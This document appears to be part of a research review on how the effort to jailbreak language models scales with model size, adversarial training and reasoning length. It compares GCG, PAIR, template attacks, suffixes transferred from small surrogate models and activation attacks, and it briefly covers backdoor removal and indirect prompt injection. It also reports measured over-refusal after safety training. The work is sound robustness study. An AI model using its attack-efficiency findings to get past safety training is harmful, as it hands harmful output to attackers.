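where s is the slope and k sets the height of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling the defense doubles the compute an attacker needs. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the defense multiplies the attacker's compute by only √2, or about 1.4. A defender who wanted to double the attacker's costs would have to spend four times as much, and a thousandfold increase in defense would raise those costs only about 32-fold. A slope below 1 therefore favors the attacker in the long run, even though each attack keeps getting more expensive.

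In the 2025 paper, attack scaling outpaces adversarial training for all the models studied. The 2024 version, which used a 5% success rate as its threshold, found more mixed results. On IMDB, the slope was below 1 and seemed to vary little with model size. On Spam, it was close to 1 for smaller models and possibly lower for larger ones.

The slope does not show how much compute either side uses in total. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), a talk on the early results, co-author Adam Gleave said that a defender can double the compute an attacker needs by doubling adversarial training, but has to use orders of magnitude more than the attacker to begin with. This compares the whole defense with an attack on one input. The defender trains the model once to protect it on every input, while the attacker has to search again for each new input unless a single string works on many. For a popular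 model that faces millions of attacks, it could be worth using thousands of times as much compute on defense as a single attack takes.

### Why size could still favor the defender

The slope shows the effect of using more compute to defend a model of fixed size. A developer who builds a larger model moves to a different line on the plot. Howe and colleagues found that larger models gained more from their first round of adversarial training, so their lines started higher. At the same defense share, an attacker had to use a larger share of pretraining compute against a larger model.

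If a developer always spends 0.1% of pretraining compute on adversarial training, the defense share in the formula is constant and only k can change. If k is the same for every model size, the attack share is also constant, and attack and defense compute both grow in proportion to pretraining compute. If k rises with size, attack compute grows faster than defense compute, even though each individual line still has a slope below 1. The suggestion that defenders might eventually gain the advantage is based on this second case.

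The Pythia results support part of this argument. Canale's target is that a 128-step search should succeed at most 10% of the time, and a search of that length takes the same share of pretraining compute for every Pythia model. The share of pretraining compute that the defense needed to meet this target fell about tenfold from the smallest model to the largest. A developer who kept the defense's share constant would therefore have had somewhat more protection than the target required on the larger models.

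A 128-step search on a 300-token email takes about 0.0006% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute, whatever the model's size. The defense used as much compute as roughly 540 such searches for the 7.6-million-parameter model and 54 for the 2.6-billion one. If the exponent stayed at 0.60, the whole defense would take no more compute than a single search at about 56 trillion parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent puts that point anywhere from 2.5 trillion to 2×10¹⁷ parameters. A developer does not need to reach that point to be safe enough, but the wide range shows that the data are little help in predicting results for models a thousand times larger.

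The curves on the plot are weaker evidence than Canale's exponents. A success rate of 2% is about 10 of the 500 test inputs, so chance can move a point noticeably. The researchers estimate the step at which the search crosses 2% by drawing a straight line between neighboring steps. This gives no value when a search never reaches 2%, so the most robust checkpoints are missing from the plot. Their absence probably makes the slopes look lower than they are, which would understate how well the defense works. The largest models had only 5 rounds, so the lines that matter most for the extrapolation have the fewest points.

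In his 2024 talk, Gleave called the balance "very offense dominated" and said it did not change much with model scale. The project's 2025 paper, which adds Qwen2.5 models and the 2% threshold, is more favorable to large models. But after adversarial training, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes were harder to tell apart than the Pythia models were, so they give the forecast little support. If the Spam slope does fall with model size, that would also work against the defender, because a larger model's initial lead would shrink as both sides used more compute.

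All these results come from models that sort text into two classes, mostly on easy tasks, after training against one search algorithm. Defending a chat model involves more than protecting a single classification, because the model can produce harmful text in many ways and its developer must also keep it from refusing reasonable requests.

### Later work on chat models

Later studies confirm that adversarial training works on chat models against the kind of attack used in training. No one yet knows whether the compute it needs grows more slowly than pretraining compute. In an October 2026 literature review, Canale found no paper that directly measures how the effort needed to meet a fixed safety target grows with model size, and named the experiments of Howe and colleagues among the closest.

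*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of unfamiliar attacks. It compares defenses on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, using 100 harmful requests. Before any adversarial training, GCG succeeded on 39% of the requests with Llama and 92% with Qwen. Existing methods of adversarial training cut these rates to between 4% and 9%. Most of these methods shift the model's internal vectors directly during training instead of searching over tokens. This takes much less compute, and the resulting models still resist GCG.

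The same models failed against an attack that needs no gradients. The attack uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful reply. These prompts succeeded on 75% to 94% of the requests, even against a defense whose training included GCG. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods train on too few kinds of prompt. GCG finds strings that exploit the quirks of one model, whereas the diffusion model finds ordinary-looking prompts that work on many models.

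They then trained on prompts from the diffusion model and also shifted the internal vectors. After this, the new attack succeeded on 32% of requests with Llama and 14% with Qwen. Raising the number of different prompts for each harmful request from 1 to 16 cut the attack's success rate on Llama from 54% to 22%. When they trained on the diffusion prompts alone, another attack that tries many random variations of a request still succeeded 88% of the time.

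Unlike the classifiers, the chat models became less useful. On XSTest, which tests whether models answer safe requests that look dangerous, Llama's score fell from 66% to 46% and Qwen's from 75% to 46%. Some of the robustness may therefore come from refusing more often. Because Hu and colleagues tested one model from each of two families, their results don't show how these effects change with size.

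Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report similar limits in Google DeepMind's models. They studied malicious instructions hidden in material that a model retrieves, such as an email in the user's inbox. More capable models were not necessarily more secure, and in some cases the models that followed instructions best were easier to attack. Adversarial training made Gemini 2.5 harder to attack without noticeably reducing its other abilities. They still recommend further layers of defense around the model, because no developer can list every possible attack to train on. The attackers in the study did not have the model's weights, so the results are more relevant to adversarial training than to white-box search.

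Canale also tested how much removing a behavior from a chat model depends on training with the inputs that trigger it. It planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When half of the safety-training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behavior. When none did, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes. The defender was given the trigger in this experiment, whereas a developer who suspects a backdoor would first have to search for it.

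Training methods that need less compute could make a proper comparison across sizes practical. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes one that avoids updating all of a model's parameters and runs its attacks on a smaller copy of the model. Its experiments are again on classifiers, and it names open-ended text generation as the next step.

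## Jailbreak tests that disagree about whether size protects chat models

Jailbreaks are inputs that get a chat model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Howe and colleagues found that GCG succeeded less often against larger Qwen2.5 chat models, but other jailbreak tests have given mixed results on whether size generally helps. A large comparison from 2024 found no link between size and robustness, while a 2025 study of three models found that attack success fell steeply with size. The 2024 comparison ran GCG on only one model above 14 billion parameters, and the models in the 2025 study differ in much more than size.

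### Six families from 7 to 70 billion parameters

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 models with 18 attack methods. The benchmark has 400 text requests: 200 ordinary harmful ones, 100 that refer to a passage of background text, and 100 that ask for copyrighted material. For the first two groups, a classifier counts an attack as successful if the model carried out the request or clearly tried to, even clumsily. This keeps a small model from looking safe merely because it lacks skill.

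Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, but large differences between families. Among models of about 7 billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests against Llama 2 Chat and 65.5% against Vicuna. The researchers concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

Three of the families support this conclusion especially well because Meta's Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and Microsoft's Orca 2 are all fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. Their 7-billion-parameter models therefore share the same pretraining. Over several rounds, Meta attacked Llama 2 Chat manually and fixed the weaknesses it found. Orca 2's fine-tuning did not explicitly consider safety, and Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations with other companies' chatbots. GCG succeeded on 46.0% of requests for Orca 2, between its rates for the other two. Fine-tuning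 alone can therefore double the success rate at a fixed size.

There is less evidence about size, because Llama 2 Chat is the only family in which the researchers ran GCG on a model above 14 billion parameters. In the other five, they compared a model of 7 billion parameters with one of 13 or 14 billion, and the success rate was 1 to 5 percentage points higher on the larger model. A twofold difference in size is too small to reveal much of a trend. The table gives the results for Llama 2 Chat, including results for a version of GCG that optimizes one suffix for many requests at once.

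| Attack and requests | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, all 400 requests | 32.5% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| GCG, 200 ordinary requests | 34.5% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| GCG, 100 requests with background text | 58.0% | 58.0% | 68.0% |
| GCG, 100 copyright requests | 3.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG, the 320 test requests | 31.9% | 30.3% | 39.1% |
| GCG, the 80 validation requests | 35.0% | 28.7% | 31.3% |
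| Multi-request GCG, all 400 requests | 21.2% | 11.3% | 10.8% |

The benchmark has 400 requests, 320 for testing and 80 for validation. The largest model was the easiest to break on the test requests, but the smallest was the easiest to break on the validation requests. A success rate near one third has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 400 requests and 10 with 80, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

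In the multi-request version, by contrast, success falls by half between 7 and 13 billion parameters and then stays level. Someone who ran only this version on Llama 2 might have concluded that larger models are harder to jailbreak.

Including copyright requests in an average, by contrast, makes large models look somewhat less robust than they are. An attack on these requests succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that smaller models often can't. With no attack, the success rate on these requests was 4% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 10% for the 14-billion one and 26% for the 72-billion one.

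### Three models from three companies

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They used AdvBench, the harmful requests from the original GCG paper, and a set of harmful coding requests written by GPT-4o. Each search ran for 200 steps with 100 candidates per step, about 8% as many trials as in the original paper. They repeated each search ten times with different random seeds.

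They judged success in two ways. The first counts a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". The second counts it as a success if GPT-4o judges it harmful.

| Requests | Judge | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | no refusal phrase | 93.3% | 68.7% | not reported |
| AdvBench | GPT-4o | 62.6% | 39.9% | 4.0% |
| Coding | no refusal phrase | 92.7% | 80.6% | not reported |
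| Coding | GPT-4o | 66.1% | 63.4% | 12.3% |

The first method does not work for GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers and rarely uses the listed phrases in that reasoning.

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, probably because their loss varies in a more complicated way and the search gets stuck more easily. They did not test this explanation, and their comparison can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models. The study has one model from each of three companies, which used different training data and safety training, and either difference could produce the same results. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, which could matter because GCG tries to force the model to begin with an agreeable response.

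A later experiment suggests that GPT-OSS-20B is unusually robust for its size. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, ran a different gradient-guided search on 40 models until it succeeded. The search took 65 rounds on average against GPT-OSS-20B, the most for any model. It took 6 against the slightly larger Mistral-Small-24B and 11 against Qwen3-32B. If Tan and colleagues had used either of those as their third model, the decline they report might have been much smaller.

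### Published results for one attack on one model

Results from separate papers are even harder to compare. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) collects five published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench requests: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. These rates span 64 points for one model, more than the 59-point gap between the smallest and largest models in Tan and colleagues' GPT-4o results.

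Differences in how researchers set up and scored the attack probably explain more of the disagreement between tests than GCG's randomness does. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think randomness is probably the main reason, but the success rates in Tan and colleagues' experiment had standard deviations of only 2 to 5 percentage points, so randomness alone is unlikely to be enough. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues' success rate for forcing an exact string differed by 27 points from their rate for a suffix tried on new requests.

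Even the ranking of models can change between tests. In HarmBench, GCG broke Vicuna-7B on 90% of the ordinary requests, which made it one of the weakest models tested. When Xiu and colleagues ran GCG for 300 steps on AdvBench with a stricter judge, it succeeded on 27% of requests for Vicuna-7B and 42% for Llama-3-8B.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report another apparent size trend. For each of three models, they optimized one suffix on 25 harmful requests. They scored the replies from 0 (a refusal or harmless answer) to 1 (a fully harmful answer). The Llama-3.1-8B suffix averaged 0.28 on new requests. The suffixes for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B averaged only 0.05 and 0.03, even on the requests used to find them.

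The smallest model was the easiest to break, but it also came from a different company. A second attack in the same paper, which translates the request and adds a role-playing instruction, worked best on the largest model. Its average score was 0.34 on Qwen2.5-32B, 0.24 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.15 on Qwen2.5-14B.

### How the test can create or hide a trend

The judge matters because small and large models fail in different ways. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, Pal (2026) found that 31% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's replies to jailbreak prompts were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with 1.4% of Qwen2.5-72B's. A judge that counts these replies as successes will make small models look more vulnerable, while one that counts only useful instructions will make them look safer. Pal also found that the automatic judge agreed less with a human on the models that attacks broke most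 often, which were mostly the small ones.

Answers from larger models can mislead a judge too. In the experiment by Orgad and colleagues, the Qwen models complied, but their answers were about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. A check for refusal phrases would have counted those answers as successful attacks. The choice of judge made a large difference in Tan and colleagues' coding results, where the gap between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B was 12 points when they looked for refusal phrases but less than 3 points, within the variation between runs, when GPT-4o judged.

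Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens the model writes could also change the measured success rate by up to 30% when the judge looked for particular strings, so they fixed the reply length at 512 tokens.

GCG tries to make a model begin its reply with a target phrase, which usually starts with "Sure". Dotsinski and Eustratiadis noticed that none of their three models naturally began a reply that way, even to a harmless request. One of their attacks lengthens the suffix one token at a time. With the usual phrase, it did about as badly on Llama-3.1-8B as their plain multi-request GCG, which succeeded about 7% of the time. When they changed only the phrase, it matched or nearly matched their strongest attack, which succeeded 71% of the time. If the larger models in a family begin compliant replies differently from the smaller ones, a fixed target phrase will make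 the larger models look more robust than they are.

A model can also produce the phrase without giving a harmful answer. Gemma-7B often began to comply and then refused. The strongest attack reached about the same loss on Gemma-7B as on Llama-3.1-8B, but it succeeded only 31% of the time on Gemma-7B. A test that checks only the first few words would miss this difference.

The same searches can support opposite conclusions depending on the step limit. Xiu and colleagues needed at most 22 rounds to break Qwen2.5-0.5B on each of their 100 requests, while the median for Qwen2.5-32B was 27. With a limit of 22 rounds, the success rate would have been 100% for the small model and no more than about half for the large one. They set no limit, and the success rate was 100% for both models.

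Early stopping has a similar effect when it ends a search after several steps without progress. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used this rule and think it may have slightly lowered their GCG results. If searches on larger models go longer between improvements, the rule will end more of them too soon.

Other programs stop at the first reply that the judge accepts, so each additional check adds another chance of a false success. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, 100 independent checks produce at least one false success 63% of the time. Models that take longer to break go through more checks, so this error can hide real robustness.

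### Tests within one family

A clean test would compare models of several sizes from one generation of one family, with the same pretraining data and safety training. It would use the same requests, numerical precision and sampling settings for every model, and a target phrase that suits each equally well. The search would have the same number of candidates and the same stopping rule at every size. The test would score replies with a judge that had been checked against human ratings on both small and large models. Repeating the search with several seeds and reporting success after every step would show whether the attack fails on larger models or only takes more steps.

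No 2026 study appears to meet all these conditions. The closest is the 2026 version of Xiu and colleagues' experiment, which applies the same rules to every model. In each round, the program samples at least 30 replies from the target model and picks a harmful, relevant one as the new target phrase, so models aren't all forced to begin with "Sure". It then adjusts the suffix for up to 10 iterations to make that reply more likely. If the search stalls, the program lengthens the suffix or samples more replies.

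Every search eventually succeeded, so the number of rounds measures how much work each model took to break.

| Family | Mean rounds to success, by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 2.0; 1.5B: 3.2; 3B: 4.2; 7B: 8.0; 14B: 17.4; 32B: 55.6 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 2.2; 1.7B: 4.6; 4B: 10.1; 8B: 7.9; 14B: 8.6; 32B: 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 3.6; 2B: 7.2; 4B: 19.9; 9B: 15.6 |
| Granite 4.1 | 3B: 12.9; 8B: 13.8; 30B: 19.3 |
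| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 7B: 2.1; 14B: 24.1; 32B: 6.1 |

The trend is clearest in Qwen2.5, where a model 64 times larger took 28 times as many rounds to break. In Qwen3, a model 53 times larger took only five times as many, and nearly all of that increase came below 4 billion parameters. Among the DeepSeek models, which were trained on outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the middle size was the hardest to break.

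If each round takes compute in proportion to model size, breaking Qwen2.5-32B takes about 1,800 times as much compute as breaking Qwen2.5-0.5B. Pretraining compute rises only 64-fold if both models were trained on the same amount of data, so the ratio of search compute to pretraining compute would rise 28-fold. If Alibaba had increased the data in proportion to model size, pretraining compute would have risen about 4,100-fold and the ratio would have fallen by about half. Under the same assumption, the ratio for Qwen3 would have fallen about tenfold.

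But rounds are only a rough measure of compute. The average suffix grew from 3 tokens on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 22 on the largest, and harder searches may sample more replies per round. The paper's notation includes a surrogate model for computing gradients. If the program used the same surrogate for every size, a poorer match between surrogate and target could explain some of the extra rounds. The judge is another weakness because it scores replies on the same five qualities that the search uses to choose its targets. Mazeika and colleagues warn that attacks can exploit a judge when they optimize for the quantity it measures.

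Tests with other kinds of jailbreak don't settle whether size protects chat models. Pal put 400 harmful requests into published jailbreak templates, with no search, and found that success fell from 71% on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 51% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 13% on the 72-billion one. Success still falls with size if every confused reply counts as a failed attack. But the two smaller models ran locally at reduced numerical precision and the largest ran on a commercial service, so size is not the only difference. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, complied 25% of the time, less than half as often as the similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B.

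In *JailBound* (2026), which tests another jailbreak method, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was easier to break than the smaller and larger models in its family. The same was true of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Pal also cites an experiment on DeepSeek's distilled models in which GCG's success rate rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

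The evidence that size protects chat models is therefore strongest for Qwen2.5, where the results of Howe, Xiu and Pal all agree. It is much weaker for chat models in general, and a developer could not use it to predict how much search a new model will withstand.

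## The computation needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5 models of three sizes

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Compute is a more direct measure of the resources an attack requires than the number of rounds, which Xiu and colleagues counted. Breaking the largest model with GCG took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest. Most of the increase came from each search step using more compute, and a smaller part came from the larger model needing more steps.

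### Success against compute

The researchers attacked 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar benchmark that shares some of its requests. Each attack ran for up to ten steps and stopped at the first reply the judge marked as unsafe. After each step, the researchers recorded the average compute used so far and the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded. They call the plot of success rate against compute a risk-compute curve. Their main measure of how hard a model is to break is the compute at which this curve reaches 50%.

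The table gives their results for GCG. The figures per billion parameters come from dividing the compute by the nominal model size.

| Benchmark | Measure | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Compute to 50% success (TFLOPs) | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| HarmBench | The same, per billion parameters | 40 | 58 | 57 |
| HarmBench | Success within ten steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| JailbreakBench | Compute to 50% success (TFLOPs) | 24.3 | 196.6 | 482.0 |
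| JailbreakBench | The same, per billion parameters | 49 | 66 | 69 |
| JailbreakBench | Success within ten steps | 98% | 79% | 67% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the larger models are "genuinely more resistant" to GCG. But each step takes 14 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, so extra steps can account for only a 1.4-fold increase in total compute on either benchmark. Nearly all of that 1.4-fold increase occurs between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. From 3 to 7 billion, compute per parameter stays level on HarmBench and rises by 5% on JailbreakBench.

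Reaching 50% success on HarmBench took about 4 parts in 10 billion of the smallest model's pretraining compute and 5 parts in 10 billion of the largest's, assuming Alibaba trained all three models on 18 trillion tokens. If the training data had instead grown in proportion to model size, the share would have fallen about tenfold from the smallest model to the largest.

The 50% figure describes only the easier half of the requests. After ten steps on HarmBench, GCG had failed on 27% of requests for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1% for the smallest. Larger models may therefore take only a little more work to jailbreak on a typical request, but much more on the hardest ones. The results of Xiu and colleagues fit this explanation. Their averages include the hardest requests, and the 7-billion-parameter model took four times as many rounds as the smallest. That result is more relevant than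 the 50% figure to a developer who wants to find nearly every failure.

### Attacks that need no gradients

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested two attacks that use no gradients. JailBroken puts the request into a series of templates, such as role-play or encoded text. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, based on the target's last reply.

The templates and PAIR both took much less compute than GCG on the larger models, and the compute they needed grew more slowly with model size. On HarmBench, the templates needed 8.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% success on the smallest model and 22.8 on the largest, or 2.8 times as much. Their success rate within ten attempts fell only from 99% to 94%. On JailbreakBench, the compute PAIR needed rose 2.7-fold, from 18.2 to 48.3 TFLOPs. A GCG step runs the target model on every candidate suffix, whereas a template attempt needs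 only one reply. At 7 billion parameters, the templates achieved 18 times as much success per TFLOP as GCG.

An attacker who wants one harmful answer would therefore do better to start with templates. A developer still has a reason to run GCG, because it can find weaknesses that ordinary-language attacks miss. On JailbreakBench, extra safety training by reinforcement learning cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 96% to 74% but raised GCG's from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training prompts, which were in natural language, unlike the odd strings that GCG produces.

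The same comparison shows how much training matters at a fixed size. Before the extra training, Qwen3-4B resisted GCG far better than the larger Qwen2.5-7B did. The researchers also tested Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, at four stages of training. On JailbreakBench, GCG needed 60 TFLOPs to reach 50% success on the base model, which had only been pretrained. After supervised fine-tuning, it did not reach 50% within ten steps. The model became easier to jailbreak after two later stages, but GCG still needed 483 and 494 TFLOPs, about eight times as much compute as for the base model.

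The compute needed also depends on the kind of harm. On the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, templates needed the most compute to reach 50% success on HarmBench for harassment, about five times as much as for cybercrime. That gap is larger than the 2.8-fold difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

### What the compute totals include

Dividing by model size assumes that all the computation in a step grows with the target model's size. But by the paper's formula, each call to the judge takes about 32 TFLOPs regardless of the target. That is more than the 20.0 TFLOPs reported for GCG on the smallest model, and more than any of the template totals for Qwen2.5, so the published totals can't include 32 TFLOPs for every judge call.

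The reported totals can't exclude the judge's computation either. Without it, a template attempt would require only the computation for the target's reply, about 0.3 TFLOPs on the smallest model, so ten attempts would total 3 TFLOPs rather than the reported 8.2. The totals probably include a smaller amount for the judge. The researchers cut each request to 1,000 characters and each reply to 1,500 before judging, so a realistic estimate would be roughly 5 to 15 TFLOPs per call.

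Compute that doesn't depend on model size makes up a larger share of the smallest model's total, so dividing the increase in total compute by the increase in model size understates how much the number of steps rose. Suppose each GCG step tried 128 candidates and each check used a fixed 8 TFLOPs. A step on the largest model would then use 9 times as much compute as one on the smallest, instead of 14 times. The number of steps would have had to rise 2.2-fold to produce a 20-fold increase in total compute.

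The Tulu 3 results suggest that each step may have used less compute than that. One step with 128 candidates takes about 210 TFLOPs on an 8-billion-parameter model, yet GCG reached 50% success on the base model with only 60 TFLOPs. A smaller batch could explain this, since a step on Tulu 3 with 32 candidates and 4 TFLOPs per check would take about 65 TFLOPs. Under the same assumptions, a step on the largest Qwen2.5 model would take seven times as much compute as one on the smallest, and the largest model would have needed nearly three times as many steps.

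The compute per step is the larger factor in all three calculations. But the number of steps could increase anywhere from 1.4-fold to about threefold, and the published totals are not enough to narrow that range. A count of steps at the 50% point would determine the increase.

The judge's fixed amount of computation also affects the comparison between attacks, because it makes up most of the computation for a template attempt on a small model. This is one reason why the template totals rise only 2.8-fold with model size. An attacker who read the replies personally or used a smaller judge would save a larger proportion of the computation on small models, so the totals would rise more steeply.

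### How much a ten-step search can show

Ten steps is very few for GCG and can change at most half of a 20-token suffix. In the paper's worked example, much of the original filler remained when the attack succeeded. The results therefore cover only the start of a search. A model not jailbroken in the first ten steps might be jailbroken soon afterward or only after hundreds more, so the order of the models could change in a longer search.

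Some of the successes may come from repeated attempts rather than from the search. In the JailBroken example, the template that succeeded on the tenth attempt had failed on the second, and the model just happened to reply differently. GCG also gets a new reply after every step, so a model that complies only occasionally has ten chances to do so. Comparing GCG against ten replies to an unchanged prompt would show how much the search adds.

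The judge can also count a harmless reply as a success. In the example for PAIR, the original request was about downloading pirated material without getting caught. After nine rewrites by the attacker model, the request was about how to share open-source software, and the judge marked the ordinary answer as unsafe. GCG is less prone to this error because it leaves the original request unchanged. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the judge limit their results.

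The rankings were stable. The researchers repeated the experiments with ten random seeds, and models that took a lot of computation to jailbreak on one benchmark nearly always did on the other. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the trend with size. The two benchmarks could still share errors, because both used the same judge and ten-step limit.

### Suffixes found on a smaller model

An attacker can avoid the heavy computation of searching on a large model by running the search on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized suffixes on a small surrogate, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tried them on Qwen3-8B. The suffixes worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose during the first few steps and then leveled off well below 50%. The surrogate's identity is uncertain because the paper names different models in its setup and results sections.

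A search step on a 0.5-billion-parameter surrogate takes one sixteenth as much compute as a step on an 8-billion-parameter target. For requests on which the suffixes transfer, a larger target does not increase the compute needed for the search, because the target only has to reply to the finished prompt. On HarmBench, the transferred suffixes achieved about five times as much success per TFLOP as GCG did when it ran directly on Qwen3-4B, which is half the size of the 8-billion-parameter target.

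This matters most to an attacker who has many possible requests and needs only a few to work. For a developer, a surrogate that misses 85% of cases is a poor substitute for searching the target model directly, because the misses could be failures of the surrogate rather than evidence that the target is safe. The developer has the target's weights and can use a small model only to speed up the search.

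Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target set the maximum success rate, and that more compute would not raise it. Ten search steps are too few to establish this. A longer search might find suffixes that transfer better, or it might fit them so closely to the surrogate that they transfer worse.

### The shape of the curve at larger budgets

To predict what a longer search would achieve, researchers need to know what shape the curve takes. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured success against FLOPs, using several model families and sizes. They fitted a saturating exponential, which in its simplest form is

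success = a(1 − e^(−C/c)).

Here C is the compute used, a is the ceiling, and c is the compute at which success reaches 63% of that ceiling. The ceiling can be below 100%, whereas Howe and colleagues' log-odds line approaches 100% if its slope is positive. Two models could therefore reach 50% success at the same compute and still have very different success rates after a long search. Wang and colleagues compared optimization, self-refining prompts, repeated sampling and genetic algorithms. Like Ehghaghi and colleagues, they found that prompting tended to use compute more efficiently than optimization. When they started both kinds of attack from the same state, the prompt-based updates made more progress. They also found misinformation easier to elicit than other kinds of harm.

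The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* gives a third curve, which relates success to the number of replies sampled from a model. The gap between the success rate and 100% shrinks as a power of the number of samples under a weak attack, and exponentially under a stronger one, such as adding a GCG suffix. These curves may look alike over a short run, but their forecasts differ greatly for a search a thousand times longer.

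### Longer reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can increase the compute needed for each search step even if the model is no larger. A search for a particular final answer may have to process this reasoning along with every candidate suffix, which increases the text length L in the formula for GCG's compute. Increasing L from 100 tokens to 3,000 multiplies the compute per step by 30, while pretraining compute stays the same. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which searches for suffixes that make a model reason for longer than it needs to, limited its target texts to 3,000 tokens for lack of compute.

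Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning also makes a model harder to break. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. In their white-box test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, where the attacker could place vectors instead of ordinary tokens. The researchers optimized these vectors by gradient descent to make the model reach a wrong answer through its reasoning. Longer reasoning lowered the attack's success rate on nearly all the tasks, although enough unrestricted vectors still succeeded almost every time.

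The benefit was less clear for harmful requests. When an attacker model could rephrase the request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, since a rephrased request may no longer violate the model's policy. Human testers, however, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. At every level but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases.

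Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open models when they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The share of cases in which QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in its input rose from about 35% to 75%, but the refusal rate for harmful requests barely changed in any model. When they checked the reasoning itself for harmful content, they found that robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew longer, because every additional token is another chance to write something harmful. Whether reasoning protects a model therefore depends partly on whether the attacker can read the reasoning, which anyone with the weights can do.

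*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, and found that extra reasoning helped those with adversarial training but did little or nothing for those without any initial robustness. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) tested a range of prompt attacks and found that their average success rate was 42.5% on reasoning models, only slightly below the 45.5% on similar models without reasoning. On one type of attack, the reasoning models did 32 points worse.

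Most of these experiments used fixed or rewritten prompts, so they don't show how the number of GCG steps changes with reasoning length. The white-box test by Zaremba and colleagues comes closest to showing this, but its vectors are more powerful than any string of real tokens, and its task was arithmetic rather than a harmful request.

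## Attacks on a model's activations instead of its input text

An attacker who has the model's weights can change its activations instead of its input text. Activations are continuous, unlike tokens, so the search can follow the gradient directly and doesn't need GCG's many trial candidates. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much control this gives over models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. With the same number of steps in every search, larger models were generally no harder to control.

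### Making a model produce random text

The attack changes the vectors produced by the model's first layer, the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Fort chooses a random string of tokens as the context and another as the target, which the model should produce next. The attack adds a perturbation, a set of adjustable numbers, to the vectors of the first few context tokens. For 300 steps, it computes the gradient of the loss on the target and adjusts the perturbation to lower that loss. Nothing limits how large the perturbation can become.

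Each step of the attack takes one forward and one backward pass. On a 100-token text, 300 steps take about 1/430 of the compute of a 500-step GCG search. For any Pythia model, those 300 steps take about one part in 15 million of the pretraining compute.

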